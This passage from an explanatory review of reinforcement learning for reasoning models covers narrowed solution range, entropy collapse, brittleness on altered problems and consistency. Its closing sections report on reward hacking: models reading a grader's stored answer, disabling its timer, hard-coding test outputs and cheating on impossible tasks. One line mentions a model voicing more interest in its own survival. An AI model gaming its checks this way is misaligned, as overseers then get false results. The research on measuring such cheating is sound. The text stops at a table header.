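| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, which barely narrowed the range of solutions. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on held-out problems rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16.4 points over the same steps, so the model was increasingly fitting problems it had already seen. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from training for too long on a small set of problems. When the team compared models trained with six RL algorithms, including the 150-step GRPO model, all six scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on MATH500.

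Adding a KL penalty did not preserve the range of solutions the model could find. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. The usual KL divergence barely increases when a model loses routes to a solution, but that doesn't explain why the penalty lowered pass@128.

Distillation had the opposite effect from RLVR. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k tested. So SFT can widen the range of maths problems a model solves, whatever its effect on other abilities.

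### Are the extra solutions lucky guesses?

When answers are short, a model can score well at large k by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would be right on average once in 1,000 attempts, and its pass@1,024 would be 64%. The base model in the test above scored 77%, so its final answers alone are weak evidence of how many AIME problems it can reason through.

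*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) responds with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the chain of thought and the final answer to be correct. It argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning, and that checking only final answers hides this.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection and read the chains of thought behind correct answers to problems with an average accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning. Among the hardest that remained, the base model had a sound chain for five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of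 six. These samples are too small to rank the two models, but they show that the base model solved most of these problems by sound reasoning at least once.

The coding results are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of unit tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates the AIME figures without explaining the whole pattern.

### Entropy collapse

Part of the narrowing comes from a loss of randomness. At each token, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and the entropy H = −Σ p log p measures how spread out those probabilities are. H is log 2, or about 0.69, when there are two equally likely continuations, and falls to 0 when one is certain. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes entropy collapse as rapid convergence to a nearly deterministic model. Repeated attempts at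 a problem are then almost the same, so further attempts add little.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to this process in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. In runs that did nothing to preserve entropy, performance R on test problems followed

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are positive constants fitted to the runs. The term e^H can be read as the effective number of continuations the model is choosing between. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, a model that hesitates between two equally likely continuations scores 0.4. When it no longer hesitates at all, e^H is 1 and the score reaches its ceiling, b − a = 0.6. At that point the model has no entropy left to exchange for a higher score.

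Most of this trade of entropy for performance happens early in training. According to a blog summary of the paper from June 2025, the team tested eleven open models from four families. The first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the eventual gain. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about one percentage point.

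Cui and colleagues derive the fall in entropy from how the updates work. When a likely token has a high advantage, the update makes it more likely still, which concentrates the distribution, whereas a high advantage on an unlikely token spreads the distribution out. The first case dominates in training because the model succeeds most easily with text it was already likely to produce.

Their remedies restrict updates on the small share of tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. The better one, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty only to those tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method with the open-source training library verl, reports that Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2% on seven maths benchmarks with KL-Cov, compared with 45.8% with ordinary GRPO. KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times higher than the baseline's plateau. High entropy and high scores can evidently go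 together, so the ceiling in the formula applies to a particular training recipe, not to RL in general. But the guide doesn't report pass@k at large k, so these results don't show whether KL-Cov preserved the model's range of solutions.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* attributes some of the entropy collapse to the clipping rule that limits each update. It proves, for random rewards and under stated conditions, that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. In its experiments, adjusting the two limits prevented the collapse and improved pass@k.

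But entropy is only part of the explanation. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, making its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Low entropy also isn't always a bad sign. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, describes runs in which low entropy accompanied productive sharpening, and advises developers to read entropy alongside validation scores. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts similar to the training prompts than on others, so the loss of variety may be greatest in the areas the training covered.

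### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. As well as pass@k, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, which means they resembled what the base model was already most likely to write. That comparison covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

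The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no reinforcement learning algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer.

In practice, though, saying that a model "cannot" solve a problem usually means that it very rarely does. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues accept on their paper's project page that the size of that probability is what matters. RL might find a solution that the base model writes once in 100,000 attempts, but it is unlikely to find one that the base model writes once in ten billion. They also discuss four AIME problems that AceReason-Nemotron, an RL-trained model, solved within 64 samples but its starting model did not. When they kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of them within 1,024 samples and the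 last after 5,120. They count this as evidence that the ability was already there, though someone who needs an answer might reasonably disagree.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an account in which both sides are partly right. A model's chance of solving a multi-step problem is the product of its chances of getting each step right. If a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete the solution in about 0.08% of attempts, and 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. Training would then let the model solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though it could already do every step.

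*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, including some on a held-out benchmark. Chance alone would produce a few such cases, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The paper includes an analysis of this sampling noise.

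A model can therefore become able to solve some new problems while its overall pass@256 falls. The paper attributes the fall to continued training on problems the model already solves fairly often. Raising a problem's success rate from 30% to 90% barely changes its pass@256, which was already close to 100%, and the update may make rarer solutions to other problems less likely. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. The base model may still be able to solve such problems, since eight attempts at problem B in the invented case would all fail 85% of the time.

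The checkpoint from which RL starts may also affect the range of solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL after SFT on the same questions raised pass@1 without widening the model's range, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It attributes the difference to SFT having already shown the model the solutions, which left little for it to discover through RL. This can't fully explain narrowing, since Yue and colleagues' maths models had no SFT and their range still narrowed. A gain at k = 32 also doesn't rule out narrowing at larger k, because many of Yue and colleagues' base models needed more than 32 attempts to outperform the RL-trained versions.

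Liu and colleagues argue in ProRL (May 2025) that prolonged RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says this requires RL that is both longer and "carefully controlled". The control matters because in Yue and colleagues' run, training for longer without other changes made pass@256 worse. The curriculum paper uses large-k sampling to measure how hard each problem is for the particular model, and chooses training problems accordingly.

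Other work supports the sharpening view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing which outputs a model favours, while leaving its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This finding covers only one kind of representation, and better output could still amount to a new ability in the sense of the 20-step example. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems where the base model sometimes finds a correct answer but usually prefers a wrong one. It proposes identifying these problems in advance and protecting them during training. Most of this method's advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems the base model could already solve. According to the paper, making new problems solvable would require something else, such as distillation, a curriculum or search.

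The disagreement is thus mostly about training recipes and about how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. There is fairly good evidence against a fixed ceiling. There is also fairly good evidence that if ordinary RLVR runs for long enough on problems a model already solves some of the time, the model stops solving some problems it used to solve occasionally.

### Frontier models and single answers

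None of these studies establishes what happens in frontier-scale training. Yue and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 because its base model is not public, and they found sampling from DeepSeek-R1-Zero too slow. They instead made a preliminary comparison using Mistral's Magistral-Medium, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and was trained by RL alone from a known starting model. With one attempt per problem, it solved about seven more problems than its starting model on AIME 2024 and eight more on AIME 2025. The gap shrank steadily as k grew, leaving little or no gain at large k. This fits the view that RL mainly makes existing solutions more frequent, but it is weaker evidence of narrowing than a clear loss would be. Yue and colleagues say that spending as much computation on RL as on pretraining might change the outcome.

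For someone who asks a question once, pass@1 is the score that matters. In the two-problem case, training nearly triples that person's chance of a correct answer, and the lost 2% on problem B would seldom have helped. Asking many times helps only if one can recognise the right answer. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Codex, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability solved only 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% from a single attempt.

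A wide range of solutions matters more to people who have a checker, such as programmers with good unit tests or researchers searching for formal proofs. It also matters to developers planning another round of RL. In the invented case, the base model would solve problem B at least once in about 15% of groups of eight answers, and GRPO could learn from those successes. Once the first round of training has removed them, GRPO can no longer learn from problem B.

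## How easily do reasoning models fail when a familiar problem changes?

Researchers test for brittleness by taking problems on which models score well, changing one thing, and measuring how far accuracy falls. Sampling many answers to the same problem shows how many ways a model has of solving it, but not whether the model copes with changes to it.

A drop in a reasoning model's score when problems are altered doesn't establish that reinforcement learning (RL) caused the drop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves 40% of the original problems and 30% of the altered versions, and that after RL it solves 90% and 75%. The trained model looks more brittle because it loses 15 points and the base model loses only 10. But it loses a smaller share of its score, a sixth rather than a quarter, and it solves two and a half times as many altered problems. RL would have made the model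 worse at the altered problems only if it had ended up solving fewer than 30% of them.

Taken alone, the drop from 90% to 75% could have several other explanations. The model may have memorised the original problems during pretraining. The altered problems may be harder, or may expose a limit the base model already had. Some of the drop may be the ordinary error that every language model makes.

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

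Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published an early test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, in October 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a second set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

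Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the best models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and its early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview all scored about 95% on GSM8K, and none lost more than about two points. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered scores far more, to about 63% for GPT-4o, 66% for o1-mini and 77% for o1-preview.

The comparison favours reasoning models, although commentators often cite these results against them. All three models started at the same level, and the one without reasoning training declined the most. The three may not share a base model, but the comparison still shows that a model can have this weakness without reasoning training.

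The clause may also mislead models because school maths problems rarely include a detail that the solution doesn't use. A model trained on many such problems could learn to use every number it sees. It could learn this in pretraining, from fine-tuning examples or from RL, and the finished model's score would look the same in each case.

Rewording test questions can show more directly whether models have memorised them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, and classed 13.8% of its questions as contaminated, meaning that they had probably appeared in training data. Rewording the questions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points across six models, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The paper takes this as evidence that part of the MMLU score reflects familiarity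 with the wording. The drops don't entirely match the paper's contamination ranking, which puts science and mathematics ahead of the professional subjects and the humanities. Some of the loss in law may come from questions in which exact wording matters.

DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently from the other models in the rewording test, and the paper attributes this to a more distributed form of memorisation. Linking this to reinforcement learning would require comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from.

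At least one popular family of base models had memorised benchmark problems before RL. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in more than half of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 4%. On a maths benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero. A reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 could therefore do much better on MATH500 than on altered versions of its problems, even if its RL had taught it nothing narrow.

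### Changes that defeat the usual method

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method of solution intact. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the method no longer works. It takes 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and modifies each in two ways. The simple modification keeps the original method valid, while the hard one makes small edits that require a different method.

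An invented example shows the difference between a simple and a hard modification. The original problem asks for the smallest value of x + 9/x when x is positive. A standard inequality gives 6, reached at x = 3. Replacing the 9 with a 16 is a simple modification, because the same inequality now gives 8. Keeping the 9 but requiring x to be at least 5 is a hard modification, because x can no longer be 3. A solver who applies the inequality without accounting for the new condition will answer 6, but the correct answer is 5 + 9/5 = 6.8.

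On the hard versions, o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Google, lost 12.9. Huang and colleagues read the errors and found that models sometimes applied a familiar technique without checking that it still fitted. Showing the model the original problem and its solution as a worked example made this mistake more common.

This looks more like narrow over-optimisation than the kiwi problem does, since RL on competition maths rewards quick recognition of standard techniques. But the ordinary chat models in the study also did worse on the hard versions, many of which are harder for people too. The errors that Huang and colleagues read are better evidence than the size of the drop because they show models using the old method where it no longer works, although they don't show which stage of training caused this.

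Removing information from a problem can also make reasoning models fail. *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems that lacked a fact needed for the solution. One such problem might say that Anna buys three notebooks and pays with a ten-dollar note, then ask for her change without giving the price. Models without reasoning training often noticed the gap and said so briefly. Reasoning models wrote much longer answers than they did for complete problems, and were worse than the other models at recognising that no answer existed.

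Here the non-reasoning models did better than the reasoning models, unlike on the problem about Oliver's kiwis. A plausible cause is that training only on solvable problems doesn't teach a model when to stop looking for a solution. Fan and colleagues found the pattern both in models trained by RL and in models trained by SFT on reasoning examples, so it seems to come from reasoning data in general rather than from RL specifically.

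### A sentence about cats

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested sentences that, unlike the kiwi clause, had no connection to the problem, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The researchers used an automated search to find sentences that misled DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model that took little computing power to attack. They then added the most effective sentences to maths problems for DeepSeek-R1.

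R1's reported error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when distracting sentences were added to the problems. The rate tripled, but the increase was only three errors per hundred problems. The comparison needs some care because a model tested with several different sentences has more chances to make an error than a model tested once. The sentences also made some responses much longer, even when the final answer was right. One of the most effective sentences suggested that the answer might be around 175, which is a false hint rather than an irrelevant fact like the one about cats.

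Rajeev and colleagues found the misleading sentences by attacking V3, a chat model built on the same base as R1 but without R1's reasoning training. Some of the sentences also worked on R1, so R1 shares at least part of V3's weakness. To find out whether reasoning training made it worse, researchers would have to run a similar search against R1 and compare how many attacks succeed on each model, because sentences chosen to mislead V3 will naturally work best on V3.

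### Larger puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, kept the rules of a problem and changed only its size. They used four puzzles, and Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. The solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

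As a control, the study compared DeepSeek-R1 with the non-thinking DeepSeek-V3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on and off. On the smallest puzzles, the non-thinking versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking versions were clearly ahead. On the largest, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well short of their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped.

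Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short paper that he drafted with the help of an AI model and later described as a joke that had gone viral. It made two serious points. The first was that a model that has to print every move will exceed its output limit on a large enough tower. The second concerned the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Some of these had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, so failing to solve them was not an error. Lawsen also reported that several models could write a short program that solves the 15-disc tower.

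Both points are correct, but they only partly explain the failures. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc tower but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc one. Yet the models were already failing at around ten discs, where listing the moves would take about 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so writing a program to solve it tests something different from carrying out a thousand moves without a mistake.

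A second reply repeated part of the experiment. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues let a model solve the tower a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit. It still began to stumble at around eight discs. On River Crossing, once they used only solvable versions, the model handled more than 100 pairs. (Large versions are solvable with a boat of four or more seats, and the solution then repeats a simple pattern, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.)

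A model's success rate can collapse on longer puzzles even if its skill at each move stays the same. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and a single wrong move spoils the solution, it will complete an 8-disc Tower of Hanoi in 77% of attempts, a 10-disc tower in 36% and a 15-disc tower almost never. Real models fail faster than this, and they also stop before they have to, so accumulated error isn't the whole explanation. But Meyerson and colleagues (2025) showed how much it matters in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had fresh copies of a small non-reasoning model vote on each move of a 20-disc tower, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Its prompts included the strategy, so the result shows that it could carry out a solution reliably, not that it could discover one.

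Time and output limits can still distort tests of current models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) revisits its own earlier claim that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were "structurally" inaccessible. According to the paper, many current models write a separate reasoning trace before they answer. Its software set no cap on tokens, so a model that reasoned at length ran past the deadline. An evaluator who counted a missing answer as wrong would conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem, when it had been too slow to finish.

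*The Illusion of Thinking* is weak evidence of over-optimisation. The models with reasoning training solved larger puzzles than their counterparts, but all of them failed once the puzzles were large enough, which suggests that the training raised a limit both kinds of model share. Any harm from the training is more likely to show up in the small puzzles, where the reasoning models sometimes found the right answer early, kept exploring and ended up with a wrong one.

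### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which that happens systematically. They varied thinking time in two ways. First, they told the model how much to think, through instructions and token budgets. Second, they sampled several answers to the same question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of short and long ones. Only the first method can show that extra thinking causes errors, since in the second a model may write more because it is already confused.

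They found four kinds of task on which longer thinking made the results worse.

- *Counting with distractors.* The model learns that someone has an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious. It has to say how many fruits there are.
- *Prediction with misleading features.* The model predicts students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress.
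- *Deduction with many constraints.* These are logic grids, in which the model works out from a list of clues who lives where and owns what.
- *Questions about AI safety.* One set asks the model how it feels about being shut down.

The failures differed by model. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details as they thought for longer, and tried to use the 61%. OpenAI's o-series models mostly ignored such details, but when a trivial question looked like a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, they tended to solve the puzzle instead. On the grades task, models began with the sensible assumption that study time matters most, then shifted weight to sleep or stress, which were less predictive of grades. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. All the models lost track of constraints in the logic grids. On the shutdown questions, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed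 more interest in its own survival when it thought for longer, a change in behaviour rather than a fall in accuracy.

The o-series failure resembles the one in *MATH-Perturb*, where a model recognises a problem type and applies the usual method. Reinforcement learning could well encourage this, since that method usually earns the reward. But Gema and colleagues varied only the thinking time of models that were already trained. A model might have overthought the fruit question just as badly before RL if made to write at length.

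The MathIF experiment by Fu and colleagues comes closer to isolating training, since there a longer answer limit during RL raised maths accuracy and lowered instruction-following. Together the two results suggest that long chains of thought have a real cost on some tasks, which training can increase or reduce. They don't suggest that shorter is better in general, because Gema and colleagues chose their tasks in order to find failures. (Whether longer thinking also makes a model state more false facts is a separate question, which belongs with the evidence on hallucination.)

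### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

People who rely on a model every day may care more about whether it gets an easy problem right every time than whether it can solve a hard one. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, its chance of getting it right in all of 100 independent attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of getting all 100 right, it would need to be correct about 99.9% of the time.

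A consistency test is the reverse of pass@k, because a model gets credit only if every answer is right. Ordinary RLVR should do well on such a test. In the invented two-problem case above, training raised the success rate on problem A from 30% to 90%, which raises the chance of eight correct answers in a row from less than 0.01% to 43%. The loss of variety that hurts pass@k at large k therefore helps here, if the model settles on the right answer.

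Google DeepMind's benchmark Humanity's First Exam is meant to measure whether a model solves elementary tasks, and slight variations on them, every time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 prompts, some with images, that cover 20 basic capabilities. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports scores for about eighteen models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, answering correctly every time on 92.4% of the question families. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model for difficult projects. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, came second. When one correct answer per family was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

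The gap between those two measures indicates that the best models' errors are intermittent, since they can do nearly all of these tasks. The error rate per answer implied by a score depends on how many correct answers each family requires. If each family required ten, and every answer had the same chance of being right, a model would need to be right 99.2% of the time to score 92.4%. Since the test includes variations, some of the gap may also reflect brittleness to wording as well as chance differences between attempts.

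Errors can also cluster on particular questions, and asking again then reveals much less. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether the research supported each one. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time in mid-2025. With an 80% chance of being right on every attempt at every hypothesis, it would have got all ten answers right for only 11% of them, but it did so for 72.9%. Most of its errors must therefore have come from hypotheses it usually got wrong. It correctly rejected only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, so it seems to have answered yes to nearly everything. Although fairly consistent, it was therefore not much use for finding out which hypotheses failed.

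Language models were already inconsistent on easy questions before reasoning models existed. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) paired hard problems with easier ones and measured how often a model that could solve the hard problem also solved the easy one. GPT-4 Turbo, an ordinary chat model, had the best average, at 92.2%, so even it sometimes failed an easy problem when it could solve the harder one. More capable models were generally more consistent, but Claude 3 Opus was less consistent in maths than GPT-4 Turbo despite being better at hard maths problems.

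None of these three tests compares a model with its own earlier checkpoint. A score of 92.4% could be a large improvement on the base model, and given the arithmetic above, it probably is. Google says that frontier models made significant progress on its exam over the preceding six months, which is the opposite of what we would expect if continued training were eroding basic skills.

### How long do published weaknesses last?

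Most of the altered-problem results above come from models released in 2024 and 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes this as a general problem, with studies published after the models they tested have become outdated. The scores for o1-mini or DeepSeek-R1 are therefore poor evidence about the models people use now, though they are still good evidence about the models tested.

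Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tried to measure how quickly findings about language models go out of date. They took 50 widely cited claims and repeated each test on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect and compared its value in September 2026 with the original effect. They called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. For example, the claim that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake would expire once the fitted rate fell to 11%.

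Of the 50 claims, 22 had expired by September 2026, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Five of the nine claims about reasoning had expired. The expired claims were mostly about simple failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, getting arithmetic in unusual number bases wrong and overlooking facts in the middle of a long document. Claims that models have trouble with questions that require two linked facts, and with instructions spread over several turns of a conversation, had only weakened.

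Claims that expired did so an average of about 16 months after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in Nature. That average excludes claims that have not yet expired, so it understates how long a typical weakness lasts. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, overstates the study's result by saying that most claims fail within a few months, because more than half had not expired, though most of the unexpired claims had weakened. The study was published as a web page without peer review, and Queen and Zou note that an expired effect can still be strong in individual models.

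Overcomplicating simple maths problems, a common complaint about reasoning models, was one of the shortest-lived weaknesses. UA.News reports that it had disappeared about a month and a half after publication. This suggests that reasoning training doesn't make the fault unavoidable. Developers evidently found a way to train it out, or to make models adjust their effort to the question.

The panel's earliest models came out two months before OpenAI previewed o1, so the panel covers the whole period in which reasoning training spread. If that training made models broadly more brittle, we would expect more of these weaknesses to have grown. This is only suggestive, because developers changed other things too, and better pretraining could hide brittleness caused by RL.

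One of the three claims that strengthened fits the evidence on lost variety. Newer models are worse than older ones at producing evenly distributed random numbers on request, as a model would be if its outputs had become more nearly deterministic. The other two claims are that models prefer their own writing when they act as judges and that their praise follows the user's preference. Neither has an obvious link to training on checkable answers. Queen and Zou compared finished models, so they can't say whether RL caused any of the three behaviours.

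Later researchers may not be able to find out either. Of the fifteen models originally named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ten were no longer available from their hosting service by 17 August 2026, about two months after the measurements. When a company offers a model only through its own service, outsiders have never had access to the checkpoint from before RL. Comparing models before and after RL could distinguish over-optimisation from other explanations, but this is therefore possible mainly for open-weight models such as Qwen2.5, whose base versions anyone can download and test on the same altered problems.

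## What does a model learn when its reward can be gamed?

A model can also score well without solving the problem if the check has a gap. Suppose a programming task asks for a function that reports whether a number is prime, and the tests cover only 7, 10 and 13. A function that answers "yes" to 7 and 13 and "no" to everything else passes all three tests, but it wrongly answers "no" to 11. The grader only runs the tests, so this program earns the same reward as a correct one.

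Reinforcement learning can turn such a trick into a habit, especially on problems that the model can't yet solve. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a harder task. Seven try to solve it and fail, and the eighth hard-codes the outputs that the tests expect. With rewards of 0 and 1, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others about −0.38, so the update makes hard-coding more likely and honest attempts less likely. If three of the honest attempts had also passed, each passing program would have got an advantage of only +1, and most of the positive advantage would have gone to honest attempts.

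Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. Outsiders can seldom observe a frontier model's training, so most published rates of reward hacking come from tests of finished models. A model receives no reward during such a test. If it cheats anyway, one plausible reason is that cheating was rewarded on similar tasks in training, but the test doesn't prove this.

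### How often do models cheat?

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes how models behaved on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the grader's running code for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the function the grader needed to time it properly, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

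An early version of o3 hacked in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. All 39 RE-Bench cases came from three tasks, and on one of those o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software differed. A model's hacking rate therefore means little without the list of tasks. The true rates may also be higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

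The model could often recognise that it was cheating. After o3 had produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Asking it not to cheat hardly helped. On the task where o3 always hacked, it described a plan to hack in its first response in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, which is enough to detect a large reduction but not a small difference.

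*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by taking coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected f(2) to equal 4 might now expect 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5. The model is instructed to follow the specification, and any program that passes the tests must have violated it, so cheating can be measured without judging each transcript.

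GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming puzzles. The 54% is probably the cleaner measure of cheating on the repair tasks, because a model that meets one altered test in a large program might take it for a requirement that the specification left out, but two contradictory tests can't both be correct. Some of the methods are hard to interpret charitably. In one case, GPT-5 wrote code whose values counted as equal to any text, so a single value could match two different strings. Other programs counted how often a test had called them and changed their answer on the second call.

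These percentages measure how often GPT-5 cheats when an honest attempt is certain to fail, so they are not the rate at which it cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

Instructions made much more difference here than in METR's experiment. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt, but on only 1% with a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. With the strict prompt, o3 still cheated on 33%. When Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt at the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by asking for human help, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. METR's prompts prohibited cheating but offered no alternative. Models may cheat less when they have an acceptable way to report failure, which a reward for passing tests does not provide.

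The evidence that reasoning training increases cheating is at most suggestive. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, cheated in only 13 transcripts across two set-ups of the 349 conflicting repair tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These comparisons are also between released models, which differ in more than their reasoning training.

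Developers now publish similar rates in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results on impossible coding problems and impossible tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen.

| Hacking rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
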